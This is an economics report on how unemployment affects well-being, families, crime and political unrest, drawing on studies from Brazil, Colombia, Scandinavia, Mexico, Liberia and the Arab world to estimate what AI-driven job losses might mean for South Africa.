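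Clark also found that people whose well-being fell most when they lost their jobs were less likely to stay unemployed. If joblessness becomes easier to bear, some people may look less hard for work, which could help keep unemployment high. In South Africa, where vacancies are scarce, this can explain at most a small part of unemployment.

Powdthavee (2003), in *Are there Regional Variations in the Psychological Cost of Unemployment*, ran a similar test on a South African survey from 1993. He used answers from 6,421 adults, of whom 736 were unemployed, about how satisfied their household was with life. For men, he estimated the difference in satisfaction between the unemployed and regular wage workers as:

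difference = −0.835 + 3.015 × local unemployment rate

Where 10% of working-age people were unemployed, unemployed men were about seven percentage points less likely than employed men to report being satisfied or very satisfied. The gap was about three points at 20% and disappeared at around 28%. Above that level, the statistical model predicts that unemployed men are more satisfied than employed men.

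This 28% is a share of all working-age people, so it isn't comparable with the official unemployment rate. Today about 20% of working-age South Africans are officially unemployed, or 29% including discouraged jobseekers. In many townships and rural areas the share must be well above 28%.

In Powdthavee's full sample of men and women, the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people narrowed as local unemployment rose, mainly because the satisfaction of employed people fell. That of unemployed people hardly changed. Workers in places with high unemployment may worry more about losing their jobs, and many support relatives without jobs. Among the unemployed, only men seemed to be more satisfied where unemployment was higher.

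Another possible explanation is selection. Where only one person in twenty is unemployed, many of those without work may have health problems or other difficulties. If the rate is one in three, the unemployed include many people who would easily find a job elsewhere. The average unemployed person would then be healthier and happier where unemployment is high, even if unemployment harmed everyone equally. Powdthavee surveyed people only once, so he couldn't rule this out, and he warns that his sample included few unemployed men.

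Other evidence also suggests that unemployment harms people even when it is widespread. McKee-Ryan, Song and colleagues (2005), in *Psychological and physical well-being during unemployment*, combined 104 studies and found that the damage to mental health did not depend on the unemployment rate at the time. People in Marienthal suffered even though almost everyone there was out of work. Paul and Moser found greater harm in poorer and more unequal countries, and where unemployed people had little protection. However, *Fixed-term contract positions, unemployment and mental ill health* reports that their studies came from only 26 countries, most of them Western, so few of those countries can have been as poor as Kenya or as short of jobs as South Africa.

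South Africans who have given up looking for work don't seem to have accepted being unemployed. *New evidence on subjective wellbeing and the definition of unemployment* (Lloyd and Leibbrandt, 2013) found that they were less satisfied with life than any other group in the labour market, including people still searching. The later journal version adds that this was especially true of the young. *Self-reported mental health effects of unemployment on young people in Mdantsane* (Mdewuka, Mhlanga and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in an Eastern Cape township with very high unemployment. The young people interviewed described isolation and a sense of worthlessness. Unemployed people may feel less shame where local unemployment is high, but they are just as poor.

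### Partners, marriage and children

Partners often suffer too. A study by Marcus, described in *Unemployment and health* (Picchio and Ubaldi, 2023), found that unemployment harmed the mental health of a laid-off worker's partner almost as much as the worker's own. Studies that measure only the unemployed person's mental health would then miss nearly half of the harm to the couple.

The economist Ann Huff Stevens writes that research on displaced workers in the United States has also found more divorce and fewer births, and worse health, schooling and later employment for their children. In Brazil, Amorim and colleagues found that children were more likely to need hospital treatment when their father was displaced, but not when their mother was. Displaced mothers and fathers lost similar amounts of income, so the fathers' distress or behaviour may be part of the reason.

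It is harder to establish whether joblessness stops young South Africans from marrying. In De Lannoy's data, married young men have about half the odds of being NEET (not in employment, education or training) that unmarried young men have. Married young women have about three times the odds of unmarried young women. Men may need an income before they can marry, while many women leave work or stop looking once they have a home and children to care for. The figures fit that explanation, but they can't show how many marriages would take place if more young men had jobs.

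### People who have never had a job

If AI mainly reduces hiring, many of the people it harms will never have worked. Most of the strongest studies leave such people out. Every man in the Pennsylvania and Brazil studies started with a formal job, and everyone in Posel and colleagues' study had some kind of work just before the lockdown. The rise in deaths after a layoff may come partly from the shock of losing a job, which a school-leaver who never finds work doesn't experience.

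The research on mental health applies more directly. McKee-Ryan and colleagues found larger effects of unemployment among school-leavers than among adults. In Paul and Moser's data, mental health improved among school-leavers who found work or continued studying, and stayed about the same among those who became unemployed. Suppose two 18-year-olds each score 50 on a well-being scale. A year later, the one with a job scores 60 and the one without still scores 50. A study that followed only the second would find no decline, although unemployment may have kept that person's score from rising ten points.

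Even this comparison overstates the harm somewhat, because the school-leavers who became unemployed were already more distressed at school. And a first job may bring different benefits from a later one. Paul, Zechmann and Moser suggest that starting work is an important step towards becoming an adult with an independent identity. A young person who can't find work may still be a dependant at 25.

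When school-leavers cannot find a first job, the main loss to their pay is probably the wages and experience that job would have provided. They have no earlier salary to measure the loss against, so researchers would have to compare similar school-leavers whose luck differed, such as those who finished matric just before a large call centre near them stopped hiring and those who finished just after. Researchers would learn much more about the effects of a hiring freeze from this comparison than from any study of mass layoffs.

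## Whether losing a job leads to crime

Studies that follow individual workers find that losing a job makes men more likely to commit crimes, although very few do. In Brazil, which has the best data, job loss raised a man's yearly chance of prosecution by 23%, but that is only about one extra man prosecuted each year for every 1,000 who lost their jobs. National crime rates often don't rise and fall with unemployment. There is much less evidence from South Africa.

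### How job loss could lead to crime

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that people commit crimes when they expect to gain more that way than from their other options. Isaac Ehrlich later extended the model to the way people divide their time between legal and illegal work. In a simplified version, a person chooses crime if:

(1 − p) × takings − p × cost of punishment > legal earnings given up

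In Becker's model, a person weighs the expected gain from crime against legal earnings. Suppose a gang offers a man R6,000 a month, his chance of arrest in any month is 10%, and he would pay R20,000 to avoid the punishment. Joining the gang is then worth 0.9 × R6,000 − 0.1 × R20,000, or R3,400 a month. He would refuse while he earned R5,500 in a warehouse, but might accept if he lost that job and could make only R2,500 as a street trader. Most people in his position would still refuse because they think crime is wrong or are afraid of gangs. Becker's model can account for those feelings by subtracting a further amount from the value of crime.

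A shortage of cash is a slightly different problem from low earnings. A man who will start a new job in three months has lost little of his lifetime income, but he may be unable to pay this month's rent. If he has no savings and nobody will lend to him, he may steal even though crime is a bad choice for him in the long run.

Job loss could also lead to crimes that bring in no money. Stress may make people quicker to fight or more likely to take drugs. Idle time gives them more chances to get into trouble of any kind. *Job Displacement and Crime*, a study of Norway by Rege, Skardhamar and colleagues, points out that these explanations predict different patterns of crime.

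| Explanation | Crimes that should rise | Where the rise should be largest |
|---|---|---|
| Lower legal earnings | Theft, drug dealing and other crimes for money | Places where other jobs are scarce and gangs are recruiting |
| Shortage of cash | Crimes for money | People without savings, credit or benefits |
| Stress | Assault, drug use, vandalism | Anyone distressed by the loss, even with money in the bank |
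| Idle time | All kinds | Days when the person would have been at work |

### Brazil's mass layoffs

Men who break the law may lose their jobs more often, which is another case of selection. To avoid it, *The Effect of Job Loss and Unemployment Insurance on Crime in Brazil* (Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio, 2022) studied mass layoffs, in which a firm with at least 15 workers dismissed at least a third of them within a year.

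The researchers linked Brazil's register of formal jobs to its criminal court cases from 2009 to 2017. The court records identify defendants only by name, so the researchers kept only men whose full name was unique in the country. About half of Brazilian adults have a unique name, because most people there have several surnames. The study covers men who lost full-time private-sector jobs outside farming between the ages of 20 and 50. The researchers paired each displaced man with one of the same age, pay, industry, state and time in the job, at a firm without a mass layoff. They then used difference-in-differences, as in the studies of job adverts, to account for displaced men already being somewhat more likely to face prosecution before the layoff.

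In the year before the layoff, 0.52% of the displaced men faced prosecution. Losing their jobs raised that share by 0.12 percentage points, a 23% increase. About 6.4 of every 1,000 displaced men then faced prosecution each year, instead of 5.2. The increase lasted at least four years and adds up to about five extra cases per 1,000 men over the first four, counting a man once for each year he faced prosecution.

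The true number of extra offenders must be higher, because only 8 million of the 14.5 million court cases named the defendant and many offenders are never caught. Britto and colleagues calculate that adjusting for the missing names would roughly double the figure, to about 2.4 per 1,000 men a year. They left out sexual offences and domestic violence, which courts often keep secret, so their study can't show whether job loss leads to violence at home.

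Arrests of men caught in the act, where police have less discretion, rose by 134%. This suggests that police being quicker to suspect a man without a job was not the main reason prosecutions rose.

About half of the extra prosecutions were for crimes with a financial motive, such as theft, fraud and drug trafficking, which rose by 43%. Robbery alone rose by 91%. Violent crimes rose by 17%, and other offences, such as traffic violations and damage to property, by 18%. Homicide prosecutions rose by 32%. Cases where homicide was the only charge rose by 28%, so robberies that went wrong can explain at most part of the increase. Need for money therefore can't be the whole explanation, and stress is probably part of it.

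### Which men, and which relatives

Britto and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to find out for which workers job loss increased crime the most. The method splits workers into many small groups by age, schooling, pay and local conditions, and estimates the effect of job loss in each. The increase in crime ranged from 7% in the least affected tenth of men to 68% in the most affected tenth.

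Age and time in the job explained most of the difference. The half of the men with larger effects averaged 29 years old and 13 months in their jobs, compared with 33 years old and 24 months for the other half. Both halves averaged 10.1 years of schooling and had similar pay. Local homicide rates, inequality and informal work also hardly mattered, which is surprising in such a varied country.

Lack of money may explain why short service matters so much. A dismissed worker in Brazil receives roughly 1.4 months' pay for each year in the job, so a man dismissed after five months gets very little and doesn't qualify for unemployment benefit. But young men with short service also had higher crime rates to begin with, and they differ from older workers in many other ways.

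Prosecutions also rose by 18% among sons who lived with a parent who had lost a job. The relative increase was slightly smaller than among the workers themselves, but the absolute increase was larger, at 1.9 extra per 1,000 sons a year. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 3.7. The sons were 22 on average, came mostly from poorer families, and were already about twice as likely as the workers to be prosecuted. There was no clear effect on brothers or male partners.

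The sons' own employment didn't change, so Becker's trade-off between legal and illegal work doesn't explain their behaviour. Their parents may have given them less money, or the household may have become more stressful.

### What happened when men received benefits

Brazilian unemployment benefit lasts three to five months and replaces about 80% of a worker's former pay. Someone who has claimed it before can claim again only if at least 16 months have passed between the two layoffs. Men laid off a few days before the 16-month mark are probably very similar to men laid off a few days after it, but only the second group can claim. Economists call a comparison of people on either side of such a cutoff a regression discontinuity.

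Men who barely qualified for benefits were 21% less likely to be prosecuted in the six months after the layoff than men who narrowly missed qualifying (about 2.9 per 1,000 compared with 3.7). Some men who qualified didn't claim, and some who narrowly missed qualifying still had benefits left from an earlier claim. Allowing for this, Britto and colleagues estimate that receiving benefits reduced prosecutions by 37%, enough to cancel the whole increase caused by job loss.

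After six months, once the payments had ended, men who had qualified for them were no longer less likely to offend than men who had not. In a separate comparison of 3.2 million benefit recipients with men who had jobs, arrests of recipients caught in the act rose by 36% once the benefits ran out.

The 21% reduction is not firmly established. If benefits made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 12. The reduction was larger (30%) and a little clearer among men under 30, with no clear effect among older men. The jump in arrests when benefits ended makes the result more convincing, because it comes from a different comparison and fits the same explanation.

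A shortage of cash best explains the rise in crime after layoffs. Men who qualified for benefits committed fewer crimes than men who didn't, even though they worked 39% fewer months in the half-year after the layoff and so had more free time. Idle time therefore can't have been the main cause. Becker's trade-off between legal work and crime doesn't fit well either, because a man would have lost his benefits if he took a new formal job but not if he was arrested.

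### Colombia, Denmark and Norway

Three other studies compare men before and after mass layoffs, and all find that crime increased. (The Colombian one also includes women.)

| Country | What the records measure | Yearly rate before, per 1,000 | Relative increase | Extra people per 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Prosecutions | 5.2 | 23% | 1.2 |
| Colombia (Medellín) | First arrests | 1.6 | 47% in the year of the layoff | 0.8 |
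| Denmark | Crimes in police and court records | 13.3 | 39% in the year of the layoff | 5.2 |

The countries count different things, and their police solve different shares of crimes, so the last column doesn't mean that unemployed Danes are more dangerous than unemployed Brazilians. The table shows that in all three places the great majority of people who lost their jobs never appeared in the crime records as a result.

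*Job Loss, Credit, and Crime in Colombia* (Khanna, Medina and colleagues, 2021) followed 457,096 workers in Medellín, a city with hundreds of street gangs. Arrests rose after job loss, most of all among men and people aged 20 to 25. Arrests of workers' relatives also rose, by about half as much. In shrinking industries, arrests of laid-off workers rose by 70% in the year of the layoff, while in growing industries the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Becker's model predicts this difference because workers in growing industries have a better chance of finding another job, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

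Credit seems to have helped as well. A banking reform created 19 new bank branches in Medellín by the end of 2011, which made it easier for people nearby to borrow. Job loss led to a smaller rise in arrests among those who gained access to credit than among those who didn't. This fits the Brazilian finding on benefits, since loans and benefits both cover rent for a few months.

In *Job Displacement and Crime* (2016), Bennett and Ouazad studied Danish men in their thirties and forties who had been with their employers for a long time. Losing a job led to a large increase in crime among these men, which is odd because Denmark is a rich country with good benefits, and similar men in Brazil reacted least to job loss. The increase was about three times as large for single men, perhaps because a married man can rely on his wife's income for a while.

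The Danish and Brazilian results differ on whether unemployment benefits offset the effect of lost earnings on crime. Crime jumped in both countries when benefits ran out, but Bennett and Ouazad (2020), in *Job Displacement, Unemployment, and Crime*, found that the payments did not significantly offset this effect in Denmark. Brazilian workers are much poorer and have less to fall back on, so losing the same share of pay may matter more to them. South Africans without savings are probably more like the Brazilians.

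In Norway, Rege and colleagues found that criminal charges rose by 20% in the year of the layoff, and property crime charges by 60%. They used the date of each offence to test the idle-time explanation. Crimes other than property crime rose more on weekdays than at weekends, which is consistent with men getting into trouble when they would once have been at work. Norwegian benefits replaced about two-thirds of earlier pay for up to three years, so few men there would have run out of money quickly, and idle time may matter more when money is not the main problem.

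### When a whole area loses jobs

A study of individual workers can miss effects on their neighbours. If a factory closes, shops lose customers, local wages fall and gangs have more people to recruit from.

Brazil sharply cut its import tariffs in the 1990s. *Economic Shocks and Crime* (Dix-Carneiro, Soares and Ulyssea, 2018) found that violent crime then rose more in regions whose industries had lost more protection. *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico* (Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima, 2018) notes that the tariff cuts also affected public spending, so job losses may not explain the whole increase.

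Their own study is about Mexican factories that lost American customers to Chinese competitors. The researchers compared towns that happened to make the goods in which Chinese exports were growing fastest with towns that didn't. Between 2007 and 2010, the loss of about five factory jobs for every 100 non-farm workers led to roughly 5.4 more drug-related homicides a year per 100,000 people. The average increase over that period was 15. The margin of error includes zero, but the researchers found the same pattern for all homicides between 1998 and 2013.

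The effect depended almost entirely on whether organised crime was present. In the 144 municipalities where no drug gang had been active, job losses had no effect on homicides. In the 293 with a major trafficking organisation, the estimate was about 30 extra homicides per 100,000, with a plausible range of 3 to 58. The effect also seemed larger when the lost jobs were usually held by young men with little schooling.

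Dell and colleagues think this is because traffickers need many local lookouts to watch for police and rivals. When factories close, lookouts are cheaper to hire, so moving cocaine through the town becomes more profitable and gangs fight over the route. Cocaine seizures also rose in these places. On this account, a few hundred recruits could be enough to start a very violent conflict, and most of those killed are traffickers. Counting offenders per 1,000 displaced workers would therefore understate the harm.

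Such violence can also rise for reasons other than job loss, though. *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico*, by Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya, examines the 1994 trade agreement between Mexico, the United States and Canada. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The downside of NAFTA?* (2026), homicides along likely smuggling routes rose by 2.1 per 100,000 people, or about a quarter. The researchers attribute the increase to higher trafficking profits after the border opened, and found that changes in workers' opportunities for legal work couldn't explain it.

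### Why national crime rates often don't follow unemployment

American unemployment rose from 4.6% in 2007 to 9.6% in 2010, while property crime fell by about a tenth and violent crime by slightly more. Spain's unemployment rate passed 25% in 2012, yet it had fewer than one homicide a year per 100,000 people, compared with about 31 in Brazil in 2017. Jordan also has high unemployment but little deadly violence. Unemployment alone can't explain why Brazil and South Africa are so violent.

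Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. Bennett and Ouazad note that Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that the economy had too small an effect to explain the fall in American crime in the 1990s. Richard Freeman had concluded in 1999 that joblessness was "not the overwhelming determinant of crime" that many people expected. In an early version of their Brazilian study, Britto, Pinotti and Sampaio (2020) quote Freeman and say they think this was partly because researchers then had to rely on crime and unemployment rates for whole areas.

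According to *Curbing Crime with Employment* (2023), a review by the Canadian think tank Cardus, unemployment is linked much more strongly to property crime than to violent crime. The link also varies greatly between studies of countries, communities and individuals. Adolescents seem to commit less crime when unemployment is high, perhaps because parents without work have more time to supervise them.

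Weak national results are compatible with a real effect on individuals. If 5% of workers lose their jobs, and they had been committing 5% of all crimes but now commit 23% more, total crime rises by only about 1.2%. That would be hard to detect in national figures, because crime rates often change by more than that from year to year for other reasons, such as new policing methods or better car locks.

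The best studies of areas point to a much larger effect of unemployment on crime than the Norwegian data on individual workers do. Rege and colleagues report that in American states, each extra percentage point of unemployment raised property crime by 4% to 6%. If one worker in 100 lost a job and then committed 60% more property crime, as workers who lost their jobs in Norway did, total property crime would rise by about 0.6%. The American estimate is seven to ten times as large.

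Part of the gap may be due to flaws in the area studies, since many other things change in a slump. Their estimates imply that the five-point rise in American unemployment after 2008 should have raised property crime by 20% to 30%. Crime fell instead, which is a reason to doubt the estimates, since other causes would have had to lower it by even more than that. The layoff studies may also miss most of the effect, because they follow people who had steady jobs. In a slump, employers also stop hiring young men who have never had a steady job, and young men commit a large share of crime.

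### South Africa

South Africa has very high unemployment and a lot of violent crime, but the two have not moved together. According to police figures, the murder rate fell from about 67 per 100,000 people in 1994/95 to about 30 in 2011/12, then rose to about 45 by 2022/23. The share of adults with a job rose by only about five percentage points between 1994 and 2015, a small change compared with the fall in the murder rate, and murders began to increase again while employment was still improving.

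Comparing provinces doesn't give a clear answer either. The Eastern Cape has very high unemployment and one of the highest murder rates. But the Western Cape, where unemployment is only 19.5%, also has one of the highest murder rates. Limpopo is much poorer than the Western Cape and has far fewer murders per person.

Inequality may matter more than unemployment itself. *Crime and Local Inequality in South Africa* (Demombynes and Özler, 2005) compared police districts across the country and found that property and violent crime were both linked to local inequality. Burglary was more common in districts that were richer than their neighbours. This fits Becker's model, because a burglar who can reach a wealthy suburb has more to gain. However, a comparison of districts at one point in time can't rule out that other differences between them explain these patterns, and rich households may also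 be more likely to report a burglary, for example because their insurers require it.

Inequality could also strengthen the effect of job loss on crime. In Denmark, job loss raised crime about twice as much in the most unequal quarter of municipalities as in the least unequal quarter, according to Bennett and Ouazad. In Brazil, local inequality made almost no difference. The Brazilian result is the better guide for South Africa because the two countries are much more alike. South Africa's inequality, though far greater than any Danish town's, is therefore not a strong reason to expect a very large effect there.

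Crime can also reduce employment, which makes the correlation between the two harder to interpret. The study of municipalities that Shah cites found that robbery and burglary slightly discouraged people from working for themselves.

No study seems to have linked South African layoffs to police or court records, so the direct effect of job loss on crime there is unknown. The Brazilian estimate is the most reasonable substitute. Both countries are middle-income, violent and very unequal, but a displaced Brazilian can turn to informal work much more easily. A displaced South African is likely to be short of money for longer, which could make the effect larger.

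The Mexican findings suggest looking at places where criminal groups are already strong, such as the Cape Flats. This large area of poor suburbs and townships outside central Cape Town has long-established gangs. Cape Town is also the hub of South Africa's call-centre industry, which hires mostly young people. If AI shrank that industry, any effect on gang recruitment would probably appear first in the Cape Flats.

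### Office workers and people who are never hired

In the Brazilian study, the relative increase in crime after job loss was about the same at every level of schooling. This is evidence that job loss could also lead to crime among the workers most likely to be displaced by AI, who are better educated than the typical offender. A clerk with matric but no savings can struggle to pay rent after losing a job, as a warehouse worker can.

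Other evidence is less worrying. In Denmark, job loss did not increase crime among university graduates, and most of the effect came from men with no more than a high-school education. In 2020, Britto and colleagues also reported a considerably stronger effect among less educated workers, but the published version of their study reached the opposite conclusion. That version tests more characteristics at once and is probably more reliable, but a result that changed between drafts shouldn't be given too much weight. The Brazilian men averaged only ten years of schooling, so the study may also provide little evidence about people with degrees.

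Many of the most exposed workers are women, who commit far less crime than men. Men accounted for 81% of prosecutions in Brazil, so Britto and colleagues left women out of their main analysis, though their results for sons included the sons of displaced mothers. In Medellín, a father's job loss led to more arrests among both sons and daughters. A mother's job loss affected arrests only among daughters, and the effect was smaller.

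The Brazilian figures give a rough estimate of how layoffs caused by AI might affect crime. In the earlier scenario, South Africa loses 4.5% of its jobs, or 756,000. If half of the displaced workers were men, which is probably an overestimate, and they reacted as Brazilians did, about 450 more men would face prosecution each year. Adjusting for the missing names would double this to about 900, of whom perhaps a fifth would face charges for violent crimes. South African police recorded more than 25,000 murders in 2024/25 alone, so an increase of this size would barely affect the national figures.

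The estimate from American states implies a much larger increase. Losing that many jobs could raise South African unemployment by about three percentage points. If each point raised property crime by 4% to 6%, as that estimate suggests, property crime would rise by 12% to 18%. The true increase could be anywhere from negligible to that large, though the higher figure seems less likely because it fits poorly with what happened in the United States after 2008.

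A hiring freeze would affect crime differently from layoffs. A school-leaver who never gets a first job hasn't had the shock of losing one, and has no mortgage or car loan that depends on a salary. But he also has no severance pay, no unemployment insurance and probably no savings, and he is at the age when men are most likely to offend. In Medellín, about one in five young men were arrested at some point in the ten years that Khanna and colleagues studied. Gang members interviewed there described recruiters who looked for young men hanging around the neighbourhood without a decent job.

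The closest evidence on people who never take a formal job comes from Medellín. Colombians who score below a cutoff on a poverty index receive benefits that they lose if they take a formal job, so they have less reason to take one than people just above the cutoff. In *Formal Employment and Organized Crime*, Khanna, Medina and colleagues found that people just below the cutoff were less likely to have formal jobs and more likely to be arrested for gang-related crimes. There was no similar increase in impulsive crimes. These people had benefits to live on and were turning down formal jobs rather than failing to find them. A young South African whom nobody will hire may therefore be under more pressure to accept a gang's offer.

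## Whether unemployment leads to protest and political violence

There is little evidence that unemployment by itself leads to armed conflict. In Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines, rebels attacked the government less when local unemployment was higher. The evidence linking unemployment to protest is stronger, especially among educated people whose schooling hasn't brought them the jobs they expected. Many of the workers most exposed to AI would fit that description if they lost their jobs or never found a first one.

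A protest is a public demonstration, usually peaceful, that may last only an afternoon. A riot is a short burst of crowd violence or looting. In an armed conflict, organised groups fight the state or each other for months or years, which takes weapons, money and people willing to risk their lives. Unemployment could therefore contribute to protests without leading to armed conflict.

### Why joblessness might lead to unrest

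The most common theory applies Becker's model of crime to rebellion. People with no job and little hope of one give up less by fighting, so armed groups can recruit them cheaply. Berman, Callen and colleagues (2009), in *Do Working Men Rebel?*, express it as:

number of fighters = N × (1 − F(w))

N is the number of people who might fight, w is the wage in ordinary work, and F(w) is the share of those people who would rather work than fight at that wage. Suppose N is 1,000. If 95% prefer a job at $200 a month, 50 will fight. If the wage falls to $120 and only 90% prefer the job, the number of fighters doubles to 100, though most people still refuse to fight.

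The theory assumes that fighting is a full-time occupation, that it needs little skill, and that armed groups are short of recruits. Each assumption can be wrong. For example, a group with weapons for only 50 people gains nothing when another 50 volunteer.

Other researchers emphasise grievance. People who can't find work may blame the government, and those who expected a good career may be angrier than those who never did. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that unemployed people are more destabilising the better educated they are.

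There are also reasons to expect less violence where unemployment is high. A prosperous area gives armed groups more to steal or tax, so they may fight harder for it. An army that pays for information about rebels can buy more of it when people are desperate for cash.

### Iraq, Afghanistan and the Philippines

Berman and colleagues tested the recruitment theory by matching local surveys of unemployment with military records of attacks. They had data for 99 districts of Iraq at three points between 2004 and 2007, about 365 districts of Afghanistan in six months of 2008 and 2009, and 78 provinces of the Philippines in seven years between 1997 and 2006. Their main equation was:

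attacks per 1,000 people = β × unemployment rate + district effect + period effect + error

As in the studies of job adverts, the two effects remove permanent differences between districts and changes that affect the whole country. If unemployment produces rebels, β should be positive.

The estimated relationship between unemployment and attacks, β, was negative in all three countries, meaning that higher unemployment went with fewer attacks. The estimates for Iraq and Afghanistan are fairly uncertain on their own, but the three together are hard to attribute to chance. If unemployment and attacks were unrelated everywhere, results this strong would occur about 0.4% of the time, or about 2% on less favourable assumptions. Violence also destroys jobs, which should have pushed β upwards, so the negative result is all the more surprising. Attacks that killed civilians showed no clear relationship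 with unemployment.

The size of the effect is unclear. Berman and colleagues report that a rise in Iraqi unemployment from 10% to 11% was associated with a drop in attacks of about three times the average number. Attacks can't fall by more than 100%, so this is probably an error in the units.

These results also don't show that unemployment reduces violence, because heavy security could cause both higher unemployment and fewer attacks. Checkpoints and blast walls obstruct traders as well as bombers. The large increase in American troops in Baghdad in 2007 can't fully explain the link between higher unemployment and fewer attacks there, though, because that link was already strong in 2004 and 2005.

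The researchers also measured what they called insurgent precision, the share of attacks on troops that killed no civilians. In crowded parts of Iraq and the Philippines, precision was lower when unemployment was higher. They think rebels there were under pressure and switched to cruder methods, such as bombs that go off automatically instead of being set off by a watching fighter. Either tighter security or better-paid informers could explain that pressure, but they can't tell from the data which one did.

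So unemployment may still have drawn some men into these insurgencies, but other forces outweighed it. All three countries were already at war, which limits what the study can show about how wars start. It does support Cramer's doubts about assuming that jobless young men are a military threat.

### Coffee and oil in Colombia

The effect of unemployment on violence is hard to test in a war zone because so much else affects unemployment. Dube and Vargas (2008, published in 2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used world commodity prices instead. They studied about 900 Colombian municipalities between 1988 and 2005, during a long war between left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government. They compared violence in places that produced a lot of a commodity with violence in places that produced little, as its price rose or fell. Local fighting has little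 influence on the world price of coffee, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a direct comparison of unemployment and violence.

Coffee prices fell by 68% between 1997 and 2003. According to the 2008 draft, the average coffee-growing municipality then had 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes and 6% more casualties than if it had grown no coffee. Coffee takes a lot of labour, and rural wages also fell in these municipalities. The paramilitaries paid more than the official minimum wage, so farm workers whose pay had fallen had a stronger reason to join them.

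Oil had the opposite effect. Its price rose by 137% between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks increased by an extra 13% in the average oil-producing municipality and 27% in the average municipality with a pipeline. Oil employs few people but brings local governments a lot of revenue, which armed groups can take through extortion or corrupt officials. The Colombian press reported that the mayors of six oil towns let a paramilitary group control more than half of their budgets.

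Dube and Vargas found the same split among other exports. Violence fell when prices rose for sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco, but increased when prices rose for coal and gold. They also checked satellite images for signs that ruined coffee farmers had switched to coca, the plant used to make cocaine, and found none.

The Colombian evidence therefore supports the recruitment theory, but the effect is modest. The price of coffee fell by two-thirds and violence rose by less than a tenth, even though several armed groups were already recruiting.

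AI could lower clerks' pay while raising the profits of the firms that replace them. In Dube and Vargas's model, violence rises when wages fall relative to the wealth available to steal. But software profits are much harder to seize than oil royalties, and South Africa has no rebel army recruiting. Gangs are a more realistic concern there, as the Mexican evidence on crime also suggests.

### An experiment with former fighters in Liberia

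Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan came closest to testing the recruitment theory directly, in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016). They studied about 1,100 Liberian men, mostly former fighters, many of whom lived by illegal mining or by occupying rubber plantations. A charity offered a random half of them farm training, counselling, and start-up tools and supplies. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups were probably due to the programme.

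Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had taken part earned more from farming and spent about a fifth fewer hours on illegal work. Most cut back on it without giving it up. Meanwhile, war had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters were looking for experienced fighters. Men who had been through the programme showed less interest in going to fight.

Because of a supply problem, some men in the experiment did not receive all their farming supplies and expected a later cash payment instead. These men reduced their illegal work and their contact with recruiters the most, presumably because they would have lost the money by leaving. Training without supplies or cash seemed to achieve little.

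Legal income can therefore make men less willing to fight, at least if they have fought before and there is a war they could join. Few unemployed clerks are in that position. A former call-centre agent in Durban, for example, has no military experience and no nearby war to join.

### Educated people without good jobs

The research on protest is more relevant to AI because it concerns people with some education. The Arab uprisings of 2010 and 2011 began after a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, set himself on fire. He had no university degree, but many people believed a rumour that he did, which spread easily in a country where many graduates couldn't find suitable work.

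Campante and Chor, in *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?*, argue that rapid growth in schooling combined with poor job prospects made the region unstable. Eight of the 20 countries where average schooling rose most between 1980 and 2010 were Arab League members, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. Most of the countries with large protests also had high unemployment or a low share of adults in work. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had also expanded schooling, but jobs were plentiful there and they had no mass protests.

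Their explanation is that the skills people learn at school, such as writing and organising, are useful both at work and in politics. When employers pay well for those skills, people give up more income by spending time on politics. Suppose a graduate could earn R800 a day. Ten days of marches would cost her R8,000 in lost pay if she had a job, and nothing if she didn't. Someone who could earn only R200 a day would lose only R2,000, so a slump changes that person's choice less. This explanation doesn't depend on educated people being angrier than others. Voting takes an hour or two, so joblessness should affect voting much less than demonstrations.

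An international survey from 2005 to 2007 roughly matches this prediction. Campante and Chor gave people with at least some secondary education in 40 countries a score of 0 if they would never attend a lawful demonstration, 1 if they might and 2 if they had. Average scores were higher in countries where schooling had grown quickly, but only where unemployment was also high. Voting showed no such clear pattern.

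In a companion paper, *'The People Want the Fall of the Regime'*, Campante and Chor compared individuals. They predicted each person's income from schooling and other characteristics, then looked at who earned less than predicted. The link between education and protest was stronger among these people. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rest on comparing whole countries, which differ in many other ways.

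They also examined changes of national leader between 1990 and 2009. Leaders were more likely to lose office when unemployment was high, and more likely still when schooling had also been rising. An increase of about six percentage points in unemployment raised the estimated chance of a change by about 36%. About 70% of that increase came from unemployment itself and the rest from its combination with rising schooling. However, they counted every change of leader, including ordinary election defeats, so this is mostly evidence that unemployment hurts governments.

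In an Egyptian poll taken in April 2011, 28% of respondents said they had taken part in the protests. Of those, 64% gave low living standards or a lack of jobs as their main reason, and 19% gave a lack of democracy. The poll combined jobs and living standards in one answer, so the results don't show how many people were protesting about unemployment in particular.

A commentary for the Economic Research Forum, a network of economists who study the Middle East, also attributes the uprisings more to disappointed expectations than to hardship itself. Another explanation is that people without work give up little by spending their time on protest. The two explanations predict much the same thing here, and both factors probably played a part.

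### How far the Arab evidence goes

Campante and Chor say they haven't established cause and effect. Their sample of forty countries is small, and people who say they might attend a demonstration often don't. They also chose their explanation after the uprisings had happened. Many countries had the same combination of schooling and unemployment without a revolt, and Campante and Chor accept that these conditions make an uprising more likely but not certain.

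Their paper contained two guesses about the future. They wrote that instability in Kazakhstan would not shock them, and in January 2022 the country had its deadliest unrest since independence. But that unrest came ten years after the Arab uprisings and was triggered by a rise in fuel prices. They also warned that China could become less stable if it failed to create enough jobs for its graduates. Young Chinese have since had several years of high unemployment, and nothing like the Arab uprisings has followed. Two cases are too few to confirm or refute the theory, but they suggest that it is a poor guide to when or where people will revolt.

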